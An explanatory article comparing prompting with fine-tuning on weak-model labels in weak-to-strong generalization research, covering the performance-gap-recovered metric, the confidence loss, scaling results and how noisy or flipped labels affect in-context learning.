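# Zero-shot and few-shot prompting compared with fine-tuning on weak labels

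## What is being compared, and how is it scored?

A capable language model trained on labels from a less capable model often ends up more accurate than the model that labelled its data, even though many of the labels are wrong. This effect is called weak-to-strong generalization. Researchers study it because people may one day have to train AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check, and using a weak model to supervise a strong one lets them test a version of that problem now. Prompting a capable model takes less work than fine-tuning it, since a user only has to describe the task, perhaps with a few solved examples. The two methods are hard to compare because they use very different amounts of information and the usual score applies to only one of them.

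### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

A language model is a neural network whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has absorbed many facts and skills that help with prediction, but it continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. A chat model is a base model that developers have trained further on human demonstrations and preferences. This training can take a lot of human input. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly 30,000 demonstrations and 3 million pieces of preference feedback for the Llama 2 chat models. So prompting a chat model may require no labels for the task at hand, but it still relies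 on human supervision.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples from one task. For example, the task might be to judge whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. Each training example is then a question, an answer and a label, and the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the label and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Some variants use less compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights. In either case, the changes persist after training, and the labels are no longer needed.

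Prompting does not change the model's weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) established the terms the field still uses. In the zero-shot setting, the model gets only an instruction in ordinary language. In the few-shot setting, the prompt also includes a few worked demonstrations before the new case, and what the model learns from them lasts only while they stay in the prompt. Base models usually do worse in the zero-shot setting than models trained on human feedback, since that training particularly strengthens zero-shot ability, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

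### A weak model in place of people

Most of this literature builds on an OpenAI experiment, reported by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Developers steer current models by rewarding behaviour that human evaluators rate highly. This works while the evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad, but it becomes doubtful when they have to judge whether a million lines of complicated code written by a model are safe. No one could test that case directly, so the experiment uses a small model in place of the human and a larger model in place of a system more capable than its supervisor.

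The design needs three trained models. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on gold labels, which they treat as correct, to make the weak supervisor. The supervisor then labels examples it did not train on. These weak labels are usually "soft", meaning they record the supervisor's probability for each class instead of just yes or no. The researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels alone to make the strong student. They also fine-tune another copy of the large model on gold labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, which Burns and colleagues say should intuitively correspond to "everything the strong model knows".

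"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tests base models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles, and the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of two replies a person would prefer. It turns every language task into yes-or-no questions, so a multiple-choice item becomes several question-and-answer pairs, each labelled 1 or 0. It balances the classes so that guessing scores 50%. It also splits each dataset in half, trains the supervisor on one half and has it label the other. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, repeated the experiment with smaller public models and lists four portions of data. Two portions use gold labels, one to train the supervisor and one for the final test. The other two use weak labels, one to train the student and one to decide when to stop its training.

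It is not obvious that the student should ever outperform its supervisor, because it is trained to reproduce the supervisor's answers, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI point out that with unlimited data, a perfect fit to the weak labels would leave the student exactly as good as its supervisor. A later theoretical paper, *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), still calls the finding that students can do better counterintuitive. The OpenAI team favoured elicitation as the explanation. On this view, the large model already has a good internal representation of, say, whether an answer is correct, and the weak labels only need to indicate which of the many things it could report the user wants. If that is right, a prompt might indicate it too.

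Using a weak model in place of humans is an imperfect test, as the team acknowledged. Future systems will probably be very good at predicting human judgements, and so at copying human errors, while today's large models have had no such practice at copying small models. The pretraining text also contains a lot of human-written material close to the test tasks, so the knowledge may be unusually easy to draw out. Despite these objections, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used the same design as a test problem for AI agents doing research.

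### The performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues summarised each experiment in one number, the performance gap recovered or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Here "weak" is the supervisor's accuracy on the test set and "weak-to-strong" is the student's. Suppose the supervisor scores 70%, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%. The student has closed 10 points of the 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 10/20 = 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor gets 0, one that reaches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative score. In the 2023 results on language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap.

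PGR is unreliable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small, because it divides by that gap. With a supervisor at 70% and a ceiling at 72%, one point of noise in the student's accuracy moves PGR by 0.5. If the supervisor beats the ceiling, PGR is meaningless, as *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes under its results. EleutherAI dropped four datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly on them, which left no gap to recover. It also computed PGR from the area under the ROC curve, a ranking measure, so its values are not strictly comparable with those based on accuracy. The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. When the OpenAI team added a label-free training step for the reward-modelling student, they gave the ceiling model the same step, since otherwise the benefit of that step would have inflated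 the student's PGR.

The difficulty that matters most for prompting is an omission. None of the three quantities in the formula measures what the large model could do before anyone trained it on the task. In the invented example, let the same large model answer from a zero-shot prompt, and suppose three different accuracies for it:

| Zero-shot accuracy of the large model (invented) | PGR of the student | Score if the zero-shot prompt is the floor |
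|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 84% | 0.5 | −0.67 |

When the model's accuracy before fine-tuning was 55%, which is near chance, fine-tuning on weak labels raised it to a respectable level. When it was 80%, fine-tuning left accuracy unchanged, and when it was 84%, fine-tuning lowered it. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5 in all three cases.

The right-hand column is modelled on the Supervision Gap Recovered, a ratio from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024). The paper tests a related question, whether training on easy, correctly labelled problems helps a model with hard ones. The ratio has the same form as PGR, but its floor is the strong model's zero-shot accuracy. Hase, Bansal and colleagues chose that floor because the untrained strong model greatly outperformed a trained weaker one in their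 experiments, so using the weaker model's accuracy as the floor would have inflated every method's score.

Both floors are reasonable. PGR shows whether a student can surpass its supervisor, which is what the OpenAI team set out to learn, but it can't show where the improvement came from. A simple remedy is to put the prompted accuracy in the student's place in the formula, which gives the 84% prompt above a PGR of 0.7, compared with the student's 0.5. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of Anthropic's experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, similarly includes a zero-shot prompt as a separate baseline alongside training on weak labels. Such a baseline raises the question behind all the comparisons, which is what the training contributed if the prompt does as well.

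### The conditions side by side

The conditions differ in how many labels they use, in who supplied the labels and in whether the weights move.

| Condition | Labelled examples from the task | Source of the labels | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | None | None | No |
| Few-shot prompting, gold labels | 5 for Burns and colleagues, as many as 160 for Wen and colleagues | The benchmark's correct answers | No |
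| Few-shot prompting, weak labels | 5 for Burns and colleagues | The weak supervisor | No |
| Few-shot prompting, random labels | A handful | Chance | No |
| Naive fine-tuning | Typically thousands, sometimes tens of thousands | The weak supervisor | Yes |
| Fine-tuning with the confidence loss | The same as naive fine-tuning | The weak supervisor, plus the student's own confident predictions | Yes |
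| Strong ceiling | Typically thousands, sometimes tens of thousands | The benchmark's correct answers | Yes |

Naive fine-tuning is supervised training with no added technique. The confidence loss adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student for keeping its confident predictions when the weak labels contradict them. Prompts with random labels serve as a control, because the examples still show the topic, the format and the permitted answers but carry no information about which answer is right. *Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) starts with such a prompt and then has the model relabel the examples.

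The largest imbalance is in the second column. A prompt with five labels is compared with fine-tuning on several thousand, so if prompting loses, the cause could be the method or the amount of data. The weak supervisor also had to be trained on gold labels, which are easy to overlook. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) used 8,000 of them, then had the supervisor label those examples and up to 50,500 more. This is fair within the analogy, where the supervisor's training stands for whatever made the human supervisors competent. In practice, though, fine-tuning on these weak labels relies on 8,000 gold labels that a zero-shot prompt doesn't use.

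Some experiments combine prompting and fine-tuning. For example, Mallen and Belrose also fine-tuned a model on inputs that each began with two weak-labelled examples. Hase and colleagues use "finetuning" for any way of fitting a model to data, including prompting with examples, but here it always means changing the model's weights.

### Getting a label out of a prompted model

A language model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The usual way to get a yes-or-no classification from these probabilities is to phrase the prompt so that the next token should be one of two answers, and then compare only those two. For instance, the OpenAI prompt for science questions ends with "Respond with 1 if the answer is correct, and with 0 otherwise." Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model gives "1" a probability of 0.20 and "0" a probability of 0.05, with the remaining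 0.75 spread over other tokens. The label is 1 because 0.20 is larger than 0.05. Rescaling the two probabilities to sum to one gives 0.8 and 0.2, which serve as a soft label.

The choice of answer tokens varies between studies. Wen and colleagues present each item as a claim, end the prompt with "I think this Claim is", and look for "True" or "False". For one of their models, Mallen and Belrose subtract the score for "No" from the score for "Yes". The method also works with more than two options, and Hase and colleagues take the answer choice with the highest probability. It does not work for open-ended answers. For chess puzzles, the OpenAI team has the model write out its most likely move and checks whether it is the best one. For school mathematics problems, Hase and colleagues ask the model to reason step by step and compare its final answer with the correct one.

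A fine-tuned classifier produces its label in almost the same way. Burns and colleagues replaced the network's last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with a two-output layer initialized with the weights for the tokens "0" and "1". Before training, their classifier therefore compares those two tokens much as a prompted model does, though its input may not include the instruction. Mallen and Belrose instead gave their main strong model a new output layer with random weights, so it has to learn from the labels even which output means "correct".

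## Does prompting catch up with fine-tuning on weak labels as models grow?

In the one experiment that compared the two methods across a wide range of model sizes, prompting caught up with naive fine-tuning only for the largest models. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally still outperformed prompting. Burns and colleagues ran this experiment to check whether their strong students had done so well because the knowledge was easy to elicit.

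### The set-up

The team chose seven of its 22 language benchmarks. CosmosQA and QuAIL test reading comprehension, SciQ tests science knowledge, and Social IQa tests reasoning about social situations. The other three come from a collection of ethics questions, in which the model judges whether an excuse is valid, whether a statement is just, or whether a description of a person fits a short scenario. The team wrote one short instruction for each task and used it in both the zero-shot and 5-shot prompts.

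The smallest student used about one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and the largest was GPT-4 itself. The weak supervisors used between about a ten-millionth and a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Burns and colleagues plotted average accuracy over the seven tasks against student size, but they did not print the values behind the curves. For confidentiality, they also replaced the dataset names in their plots with numbers. Readers can see a fairly clear ranking of the methods at each end of the size range, but they can't determine the exact margins, the precise size at which the curves cross, or which tasks moved the average.

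### With gold labels

The first comparison, which doesn't use weak supervision, is between zero-shot prompting, 5-shot prompting with gold labels, and fine-tuning on gold labels (the strong ceiling). Both kinds of prompting did poorly at most model sizes, but their accuracy rose steeply among the larger models. For the largest models, 5-shot prompting became competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks.

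When five examples work nearly as well as a whole dataset, the model can't have learned much from the rest of the dataset that it needed for the test. Burns and colleagues concluded that it is relatively easy to get task-relevant knowledge out of very large models.

A small base model that scores near 50% with a prompt and much higher after fine-tuning may have lacked the knowledge, or it may have had the knowledge but failed to infer the task from the prompt. The accuracy curves cannot distinguish these explanations, because fine-tuning on gold labels would fix either problem.

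### With weak labels

The researchers then replaced the gold labels in the 5-shot prompt with labels from a weak supervisor. This lowered accuracy, though by less when the supervisor was stronger. So the supervisor's mistakes reduce accuracy in prompting as well as in training.

If the supervisor is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a five-example prompt has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of containing only correct labels. On average, 1.5 of the five labels are wrong.

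The comparison that matters most here puts the weak-label prompt beside the two kinds of fine-tuning on weak labels:

| Size of the strong student | 5-shot prompt with weak labels against naive fine-tuning | 5-shot prompt with weak labels against the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Prompt clearly worse | Prompt clearly worse |
| Largest | Prompt about as good, or better | Prompt generally worse |

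In the 2024 conference version of the paper, Burns and colleagues reported a slightly different comparison, between prompting with five gold labels and fine-tuning on weak labels. Although this setup favours prompting, the results were similar. Prompting became competitive only at the very largest model sizes, while fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better and had a significant lead at small and intermediate sizes.

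### The same sizes where weak-to-strong results look best

Naive fine-tuning also improves with scale, so prompting must improve faster to catch up. Across all 22 language benchmarks, naive fine-tuning recovered more than 0.2 of the performance gap, even when a very weak supervisor trained a student with many orders of magnitude more compute. The median performance gap recovered (PGR) rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 0.5 for the largest students.

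PGR rises with student size in these figures, but that alone doesn't show that weak supervision becomes more useful. For the largest students, five examples in a prompt do as well as naive fine-tuning and so recover the same share of the gap. Their PGR above 0.5 therefore can't be credited to training on thousands of weak labels, at least for the average of the seven tasks. Small students have a lower PGR, but it is easier to credit to that training because fine-tuning does much better than prompting.

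The two sets of results are not perfectly comparable because the PGR figures are medians over 22 tasks, while the prompting curves are averages over seven tasks that Burns and colleagues chose as representative. They also called the prompting comparison an initial experiment.

A second comparison, on chess puzzles, has only a zero-shot baseline. The prompt is the moves of a game up to the puzzle position, in standard notation. It needs no instruction because the pretraining data included many games in this format. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned each student on 50,000 puzzles labelled by a weaker model.

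Zero-shot accuracy on the puzzles rose with model size. For any given supervisor, PGR from naive fine-tuning fell as the student grew, unlike on the language tasks. With the weakest supervisors, the students' accuracy barely rose with size. Fine-tuning on labels from much weaker supervisors therefore left some students less accurate than a model of the same size prompted zero-shot. The team reported no prompting curve for its third setting, the reward-modelling data, where naive fine-tuning usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

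### Why size helps prompting more

To get an item right, a prompted model must have the relevant knowledge and work out from a few lines of text which question to answer. Both abilities improve with scale. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), the 2020 paper that set out the terms zero-shot and few-shot found that few-shot performance rises faster with model size than zero-shot performance, so larger models also make better use of the examples.

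Fine-tuning on thousands of labelled items makes the task clear to a model of any size. This helps small models a lot but large models less, because large models can already work out the task from an instruction and a handful of examples. As models grow, they become better both at doing the task and at understanding it from a prompt. Prompted accuracy benefits from both improvements and fine-tuned accuracy mainly from the first, so the gap between them narrows. Consistent with this, Mallen and Belrose found that larger models needed fewer fine-tuning examples to reach high accuracy on a broad knowledge test.

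This explains why prompting catches up, but it gives no reason for prompting to overtake. For that, the errors in the weak labels matter. On a two-way task, a student's accuracy depends on how often it agrees with its supervisor in two situations:

$$\text{student accuracy} = w\,c + (1-w)(1-e)$$

Here $w$ is the supervisor's accuracy, $c$ is the share of the supervisor's correct answers that the student also gives, and $e$ is the share of the supervisor's errors that the student copies. In an invented example, the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student matches 90% of its correct answers and copies 60% of its errors. The student's accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%. If the student copied only 40% of the errors, its accuracy would be 81%.

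Burns and colleagues found that their naively fine-tuned students agreed with the supervisor on the test items more often than the supervisor was right, which means the students had copied some of its mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though the training rewarded copying and larger networks have more capacity to do it. This is a large part of why naive fine-tuning improves with scale.

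Some copying remained even so, and it grew during training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, stopping training at the best point according to gold labels would have raised the PGR of naive fine-tuning by about 0.15 compared with the stopping rule used, which relied on weak labels. This isn't possible in practice because it requires the correct answers, but it gives a rough estimate of the damage. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, a PGR increase of 0.15 equals three points of accuracy, which is enough to change the order of two methods whose curves are close together.

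A prompt with five weak labels gives the model far fewer errors to copy than fine-tuning on thousands of them, and a zero-shot prompt gives it none. As a model's own knowledge improves, the errors it picks up in fine-tuning make up a larger share of its remaining mistakes, and at some point they outweigh the extra information in the labels. This is an inference from the agreement measurements, since no one has measured the trade-off directly. It fits the chess results, where the students that fell below their zero-shot accuracy were those with much weaker supervisors.

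Another reason, Burns and colleagues suggested, is that overlap between pretraining text and test tasks helps prompting more than fine-tuning. If they are right, part of the advantage of scale comes from the choice of benchmarks.

### Why the confidence loss stays ahead

The confidence loss changes what the student trains towards. For each example the target is a mixture:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat{f}_t(x)$$

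The first term, $f_w(x)$, is the weak label, expressed as a probability. The second, $\hat{f}_t(x)$, is the student's current prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Training starts with $\alpha$ at zero, so the student learns from weak labels alone. Over the first fifth of training, $\alpha$ rises to 0.5 for most students and 0.75 for the largest.

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct, while a very large student rounds its prediction to 1. Naive fine-tuning pushes the student towards 0.3. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, and the student becomes more confident in its disagreement with the supervisor.

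This substantially reduced the copying of errors. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For small students, it did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning, as expected if their own predictions are unreliable.

The method that beats prompting for the largest students takes three quarters of its final training target from the student's own predictions and one quarter from the weak labels. It is therefore already close to a model training on its own answers, with weak labels to start it off. The researchers also set the rounding threshold so that exactly half the examples in each batch count as positive, which builds in the fact that the test classes are balanced. The instructions in the prompts did not mention this balance, so the method has an advantage over prompting that is unrelated to the supervisor. Setting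 the threshold this way made little difference for most pairs of models, but it improved the results significantly in a few settings.

### On newer models

Several later experiments repeat parts of the 2023 comparison, and their results for small models agree with it. Mallen and Belrose found that few-shot prompting with weak labels averaged 58% on three benchmarks with Llama-3 8B, a public base model with about 8 billion weights, and that fine-tuning on a few hundred weak labels did better. The confidence loss gave them no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, which also matches the 2023 results for small students.

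Lang, Huang and Li (2025) most directly repeat the fine-tuning half of the comparison in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained Qwen-14B, a public model with 14 billion weights, on labels from two weaker models, GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) and Qwen-1.8B (a smaller relative of Qwen-14B).

| Supervisor | Task | Supervisor accuracy | Naive fine-tuning (PGR) | Confidence loss (PGR) | Strong ceiling |
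|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% (0.46) | 82.2% (0.61) | 93.4% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% (0.04) | 62.2% (−0.11) | 89.9% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% (0.21) | 73.4% (0.27) | 89.7% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% (0.45) | 89.5% (0.59) | 93.4% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% (0.18) | 82.5% (0.33) | 89.9% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% (0.21) | 81.3% (0.21) | 89.7% |

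Naive fine-tuning beat the supervisor in all six cases, though by only a point when GPT-2 labeled BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. The confidence loss helped in four cases, made no real difference in one, and in one left the student less accurate than GPT-2 itself. BoolQ was not among the seven tasks in the 2023 prompting comparison, so the confidence loss may not beat prompting on every task or with every model, as it did there.

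Lang and colleagues plotted Qwen-14B's few-shot accuracy on several benchmarks to show which were hard, but did not compare it with the accuracy of students trained on weak labels. They also used only one size of student, so their results cannot show a trend with model size. The evidence on how prompting and fine-tuning on weak labels compare as models grow still comes from a single 2023 experiment, whose largest model was GPT-4.

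The closest newer evidence on scale addresses a related question, whether larger models have less need for outside labels. Wen and colleagues compared gold labels with labels that a base model produced itself by searching for answers that fit together. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, where the model judges whether each proposed answer to a question is correct. With 8 billion weights, the self-produced labels did moderately worse than gold labels, but with 70 billion the two were comparable, at 90.9% and 92.0%.

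This agrees with the 2023 trend in one respect, since the larger model needed less outside help. But the 70-billion-parameter model scored only about 60% on the same benchmark with a zero-shot prompt. It had the knowledge, but a plain prompt did not draw it out. The same model reached 81.9% when the researchers fine-tuned it on imperfect labels from GPT-4o, a commercial chat model. GPT-4o is not a weak supervisor in the usual sense, because it is a strong model trained with extensive human feedback.

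There are reasons to be cautious about both ends of that comparison. In a replication attempt, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found a stray space at the end of the original prompts that may have lowered accuracy. They also raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 13 points over zero-shot by adding four examples with random labels, so the 60% figure understates how well a simple prompt can do.

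The self-labelling result may be too high, for a different reason. TruthfulQA pairs each question with several answers, and the search procedure forces the labels on those answers to be consistent. Some groups of answers share the same correct label, so if the model recognizes one as plainly false, the consistency rule can settle the others even where the model was unsure. A larger model probably recognizes more of these plainly false answers, which could account for some of the improvement between the two sizes. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test that possibility. They also had trouble reproducing the self-labelling method on two other datasets.

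Another experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests the opposite about scale. They trained reward models from two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more capable Claude 4 Sonnet, on 5,000 pairs of replies. The labels came either from the model itself or from human raters, at the quality Anthropic uses in production. Average accuracy with self-produced labels rose from 0.69 for Haiku to 0.79 for Sonnet. However, self-produced labels gave slightly higher accuracy than human labels for Haiku and lower accuracy for Sonnet. On two hard test sets, one of chat and one of mathematics, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while Sonnet trained on human labels reached 0.66. A larger model can make better use of both its own knowledge and good labels, and on these tasks its use of good labels improved more.

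## Do the labels in the prompt have to be correct?

The labels in a prompt don't always have to be correct. Whether wrong labels lower accuracy depends mostly on what the model needs the examples for. Burns and colleagues found that accuracy fell somewhat when they put weak labels in a 5-shot prompt, and fell less when the supervisor was stronger. Other researchers have put random labels in a prompt, or only wrong ones, and seen accuracy barely change. Where wrong labels do little harm, a weak supervisor can supply a prompt's examples nearly as well as an expert can.

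### Recognising a task and learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two things a model can do with labelled examples. Task recognition means working out which familiar task the user wants, then doing it with abilities from pretraining. Task learning means learning a link between inputs and labels that the model did not have before.

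If a prompt contains a few film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", a model trained on many reviews only has to identify the task as judging sentiment. The reviews and the two label words make that clear even if every label is wrong. If the labels are "7" and "3" instead, the model can learn which number goes with praise only from the examples, so their labels have to be correct.

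### Few-shot prompting as inference about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offered a theory of why recognition works at all. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading. A few-shot prompt sets off the same inference, except that the hidden thing is now the task the examples share. For a list of candidate tasks $t$, the theory amounts to

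$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{t} p(y \mid x, t)\; p(t \mid D)$$

Here $D$ is the set of examples in the prompt, $x$ the new input and $y$ the answer. The first factor, $p(y \mid x, t)$, is the probability that the model would give answer $y$ if it were sure the task was $t$. The second, $p(t \mid D)$, is the probability of that task given the examples. On this account, a prompt changes only the second factor, so it can make the model more certain which task to do but not better at doing it.

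By Bayes' rule, the odds between two tasks after the examples equal the odds before them, multiplied by how much better one task explains the examples than the other. Take an invented case with two candidate tasks, "is this answer true?" and "would most people believe this answer?". The model starts out finding them equally likely. The prompt has five examples, the tasks call for opposite labels on all five, and the model expects any label to be wrong 20% of the time. A label that fits the first task is then four times as likely under that task as under the second (0.8 against 0.2), and a label that fits the second task is four times as likely the other way. If truth is the intended task, and four labels are right and one is wrong, the odds are

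$$\frac{4^4}{4} = 4^3 = 64$$

to 1 for the intended task, a probability of about 98.5%. Five right labels would have given 1,024 to 1. The wrong label removed most of the evidence and hardly changed the answer.

The starting odds matter as much as the labels. If an instruction had already made the intended task 1,000 times as likely as its rival, all five labels in a five-example prompt would have to be wrong to bring the odds down to about even. Random labels are harmless when the starting odds are this high, which is common because models have seen most benchmark tasks many times in pretraining.

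Real models update more slowly than this arithmetic predicts. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) fitted the Bayesian account to three chat models of 7 to 9 billion weights, prompted with up to 128 examples of an unusual persona or of sentiment labels with swapped meanings. The fit had a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data, but only on the assumption that evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. If it grew with the square root of that number, for instance, the five examples above would leave odds of about 6 to 1 instead of 64 to 1.

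The more serious weakness of the worked example is that its errors are random, while a weak supervisor's errors may not be. Suppose the supervisor shares popular misconceptions, and truth and popular belief agree on 80% of a dataset. The supervisor's labels are then 80% accurate, as before. But the examples where truth and popular belief agree don't help the model distinguish labeling the truth from predicting popular belief, and the remaining examples all point to the wrong task. Adding more of these labels increases the probability the model assigns to the wrong task.

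### Random and flipped labels in older models

The best-known evidence that correct labels hardly matter is in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022). They tested six language models, ranging from 774 million weights to 175 billion (GPT-3), with two prompting styles each, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. The prompts held 16 examples by default. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly every model, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

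Other changes lowered scores more. When the researchers kept the labels but swapped the example inputs for unrelated sentences, scores for several models fell by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points in the ordinary prompting style. So the examples helped mainly by showing the subject matter, the permitted answers and the layout. Because random labels need no annotator, Min and colleagues concluded that a bare zero-shot baseline understates the accuracy available without labelled data.

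However, their averages include some large losses. On a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion weights, by nearly 14 points. Random labels are also a mild test, because about half of them are correct when a task has two possible labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that flipping every label usually made the LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse in cases where they had done better than guessing before the flip.

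Model size explains much of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues tested three model families on 16 classification datasets with gold labels, random labels, and arbitrary numbers in place of the label words. Accuracy with random labels, which reflects only how well a model recognizes the task, stayed roughly flat as the models grew from 350 million to 175 billion weights. Gold labels were hardly better than random ones for small models but clearly better for large ones. Accuracy with arbitrary numbers, which a model can use only by learning from the example pairs, was poor in small models and rose steeply with size. With 16 examples, the largest models in two of the families were as accurate with arbitrary numbers as with gold labels.

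Pan and colleagues noted that a large model might be mapping the numbers back to a concept from pretraining, in which case it would be doing an advanced form of recognition rather than learning a new task from the prompt. For example, a model that learns that "7" means praise has learned a new label for something it could already judge.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 examples per class and scored the answers against the true labels. Small models' accuracy changed little. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all of them flipped, close to the 9.7% it would have scored by following the flipped labels perfectly. The largest base models in Google's PaLM family fell as low as 31%, but versions trained to follow instructions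 never did worse than guessing. A larger model can therefore gain more from correct labels and lose more from consistently wrong ones, although instruction training reduces the second effect.

### Noisy examples in newer models

Small models, at least chat models, no longer ignore flipped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model eight examples with either correct or systematically swapped labels.

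| Task | Zero-shot | 8 correct labels | 8 flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Paraphrases in news text (MRPC) | 69.2% | 64.6% | 44.7% |
| Average of eight tasks | 69.5% | 79.3% | 52.8% |

On sentiment, flipped labels lowered accuracy from 90% zero-shot to about chance. Had the model learned the reversed task, accuracy would have fallen close to zero. The result for duplicate questions is stranger and probably more informative. Zero-shot accuracy was below 50% on a yes-or-no task, so the model must have misread the question or strongly favored one answer. Eight examples with every label wrong raised accuracy by 31 points, to within 7 points of the result with correct labels. On the paraphrase task, even correctly labeled examples lowered accuracy.

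Flipping the labels also tests what the examples are doing. A model that learns a mapping from scratch should learn the reversed mapping just as easily, because nothing about the pairs favours one direction. A model that already has the right concept should improve only with correct labels. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) uses this control on a task no model could have practised in pretraining, telling apart two kinds of random disturbance to the model's own internal activity. Qwen3-32B, a public model with 32 billion weights, improved only with the correct labels. Gemma4-31B, another public model, showed the same pattern much more weakly. The examples seem to have brought out a tendency both models already had. This control is easy to run, and weak-to-strong experiments could use it too.

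In tests on toy tasks, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *From Compression to Expansion* that accuracy fell little until about 40% of the examples were wrong, then dropped rapidly. They also found that errors late in the prompt did more harm than errors near the start. The Bayesian formula gives a loosely similar result for the 40% threshold. With their usual 15 examples, 40% wrong means nine right and six wrong. If all six wrong examples fitted a single rival task, the odds would again be $4^3$, or 64 to 1, in favour of the correct task.

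Errors in worked solutions hurt accuracy more than wrong labels do. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes prompts whose examples contained false reasoning. On a coin-flip puzzle with a yes-or-no answer, accuracy held steady as more of these examples were added. With 40 of them in the prompt, accuracy had halved on questions about dates and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The suggested reason is that a model can still link the right answers to certain patterns when only two answers are possible, but not when answers are open-ended.

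### Random labels against gold labels

Shrivastava and colleagues ran the most useful test for this comparison, because they used the same benchmarks and base models as Wen and colleagues' self-labelling work and varied only the labels in the prompt. The results differ sharply by task.

On Alpaca, a task of judging how helpful a reply is, prompting with one randomly labeled example was significantly more accurate than zero-shot prompting and came within 1 point of few-shot prompting with gold labels. The base model, Llama 3.1 70B, evidently could already judge helpfulness, and the example only had to show the question's format. Collecting weak or gold labels to put in the prompt would therefore improve accuracy on this task by almost nothing over a random label.

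The result was different on GSM8K, where Llama 3.1 8B judged whether a proposed solution was correct. Four examples with random labels added about 10 points over zero-shot prompting, but accuracy then stayed near 61% with more such examples. With gold labels it kept rising, to about 68% at 16 examples. Zero-shot accuracy must have been close to 50%, the level of random guessing, so random labels supplied a little over half of the total gain and correct labels the rest. Those last 7 points may not reflect task learning, though. Sixteen correct labels might have taught the model something about checking arithmetic, or they might only have made it surer that the question was about correctness rather than, say, how tidy the working looked. Nobody reran the experiment with flipped labels, so the result fits either explanation.

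TruthfulQA falls in between. Four examples with random labels added 13 points, but the model still scored lower than it could with gold labels.

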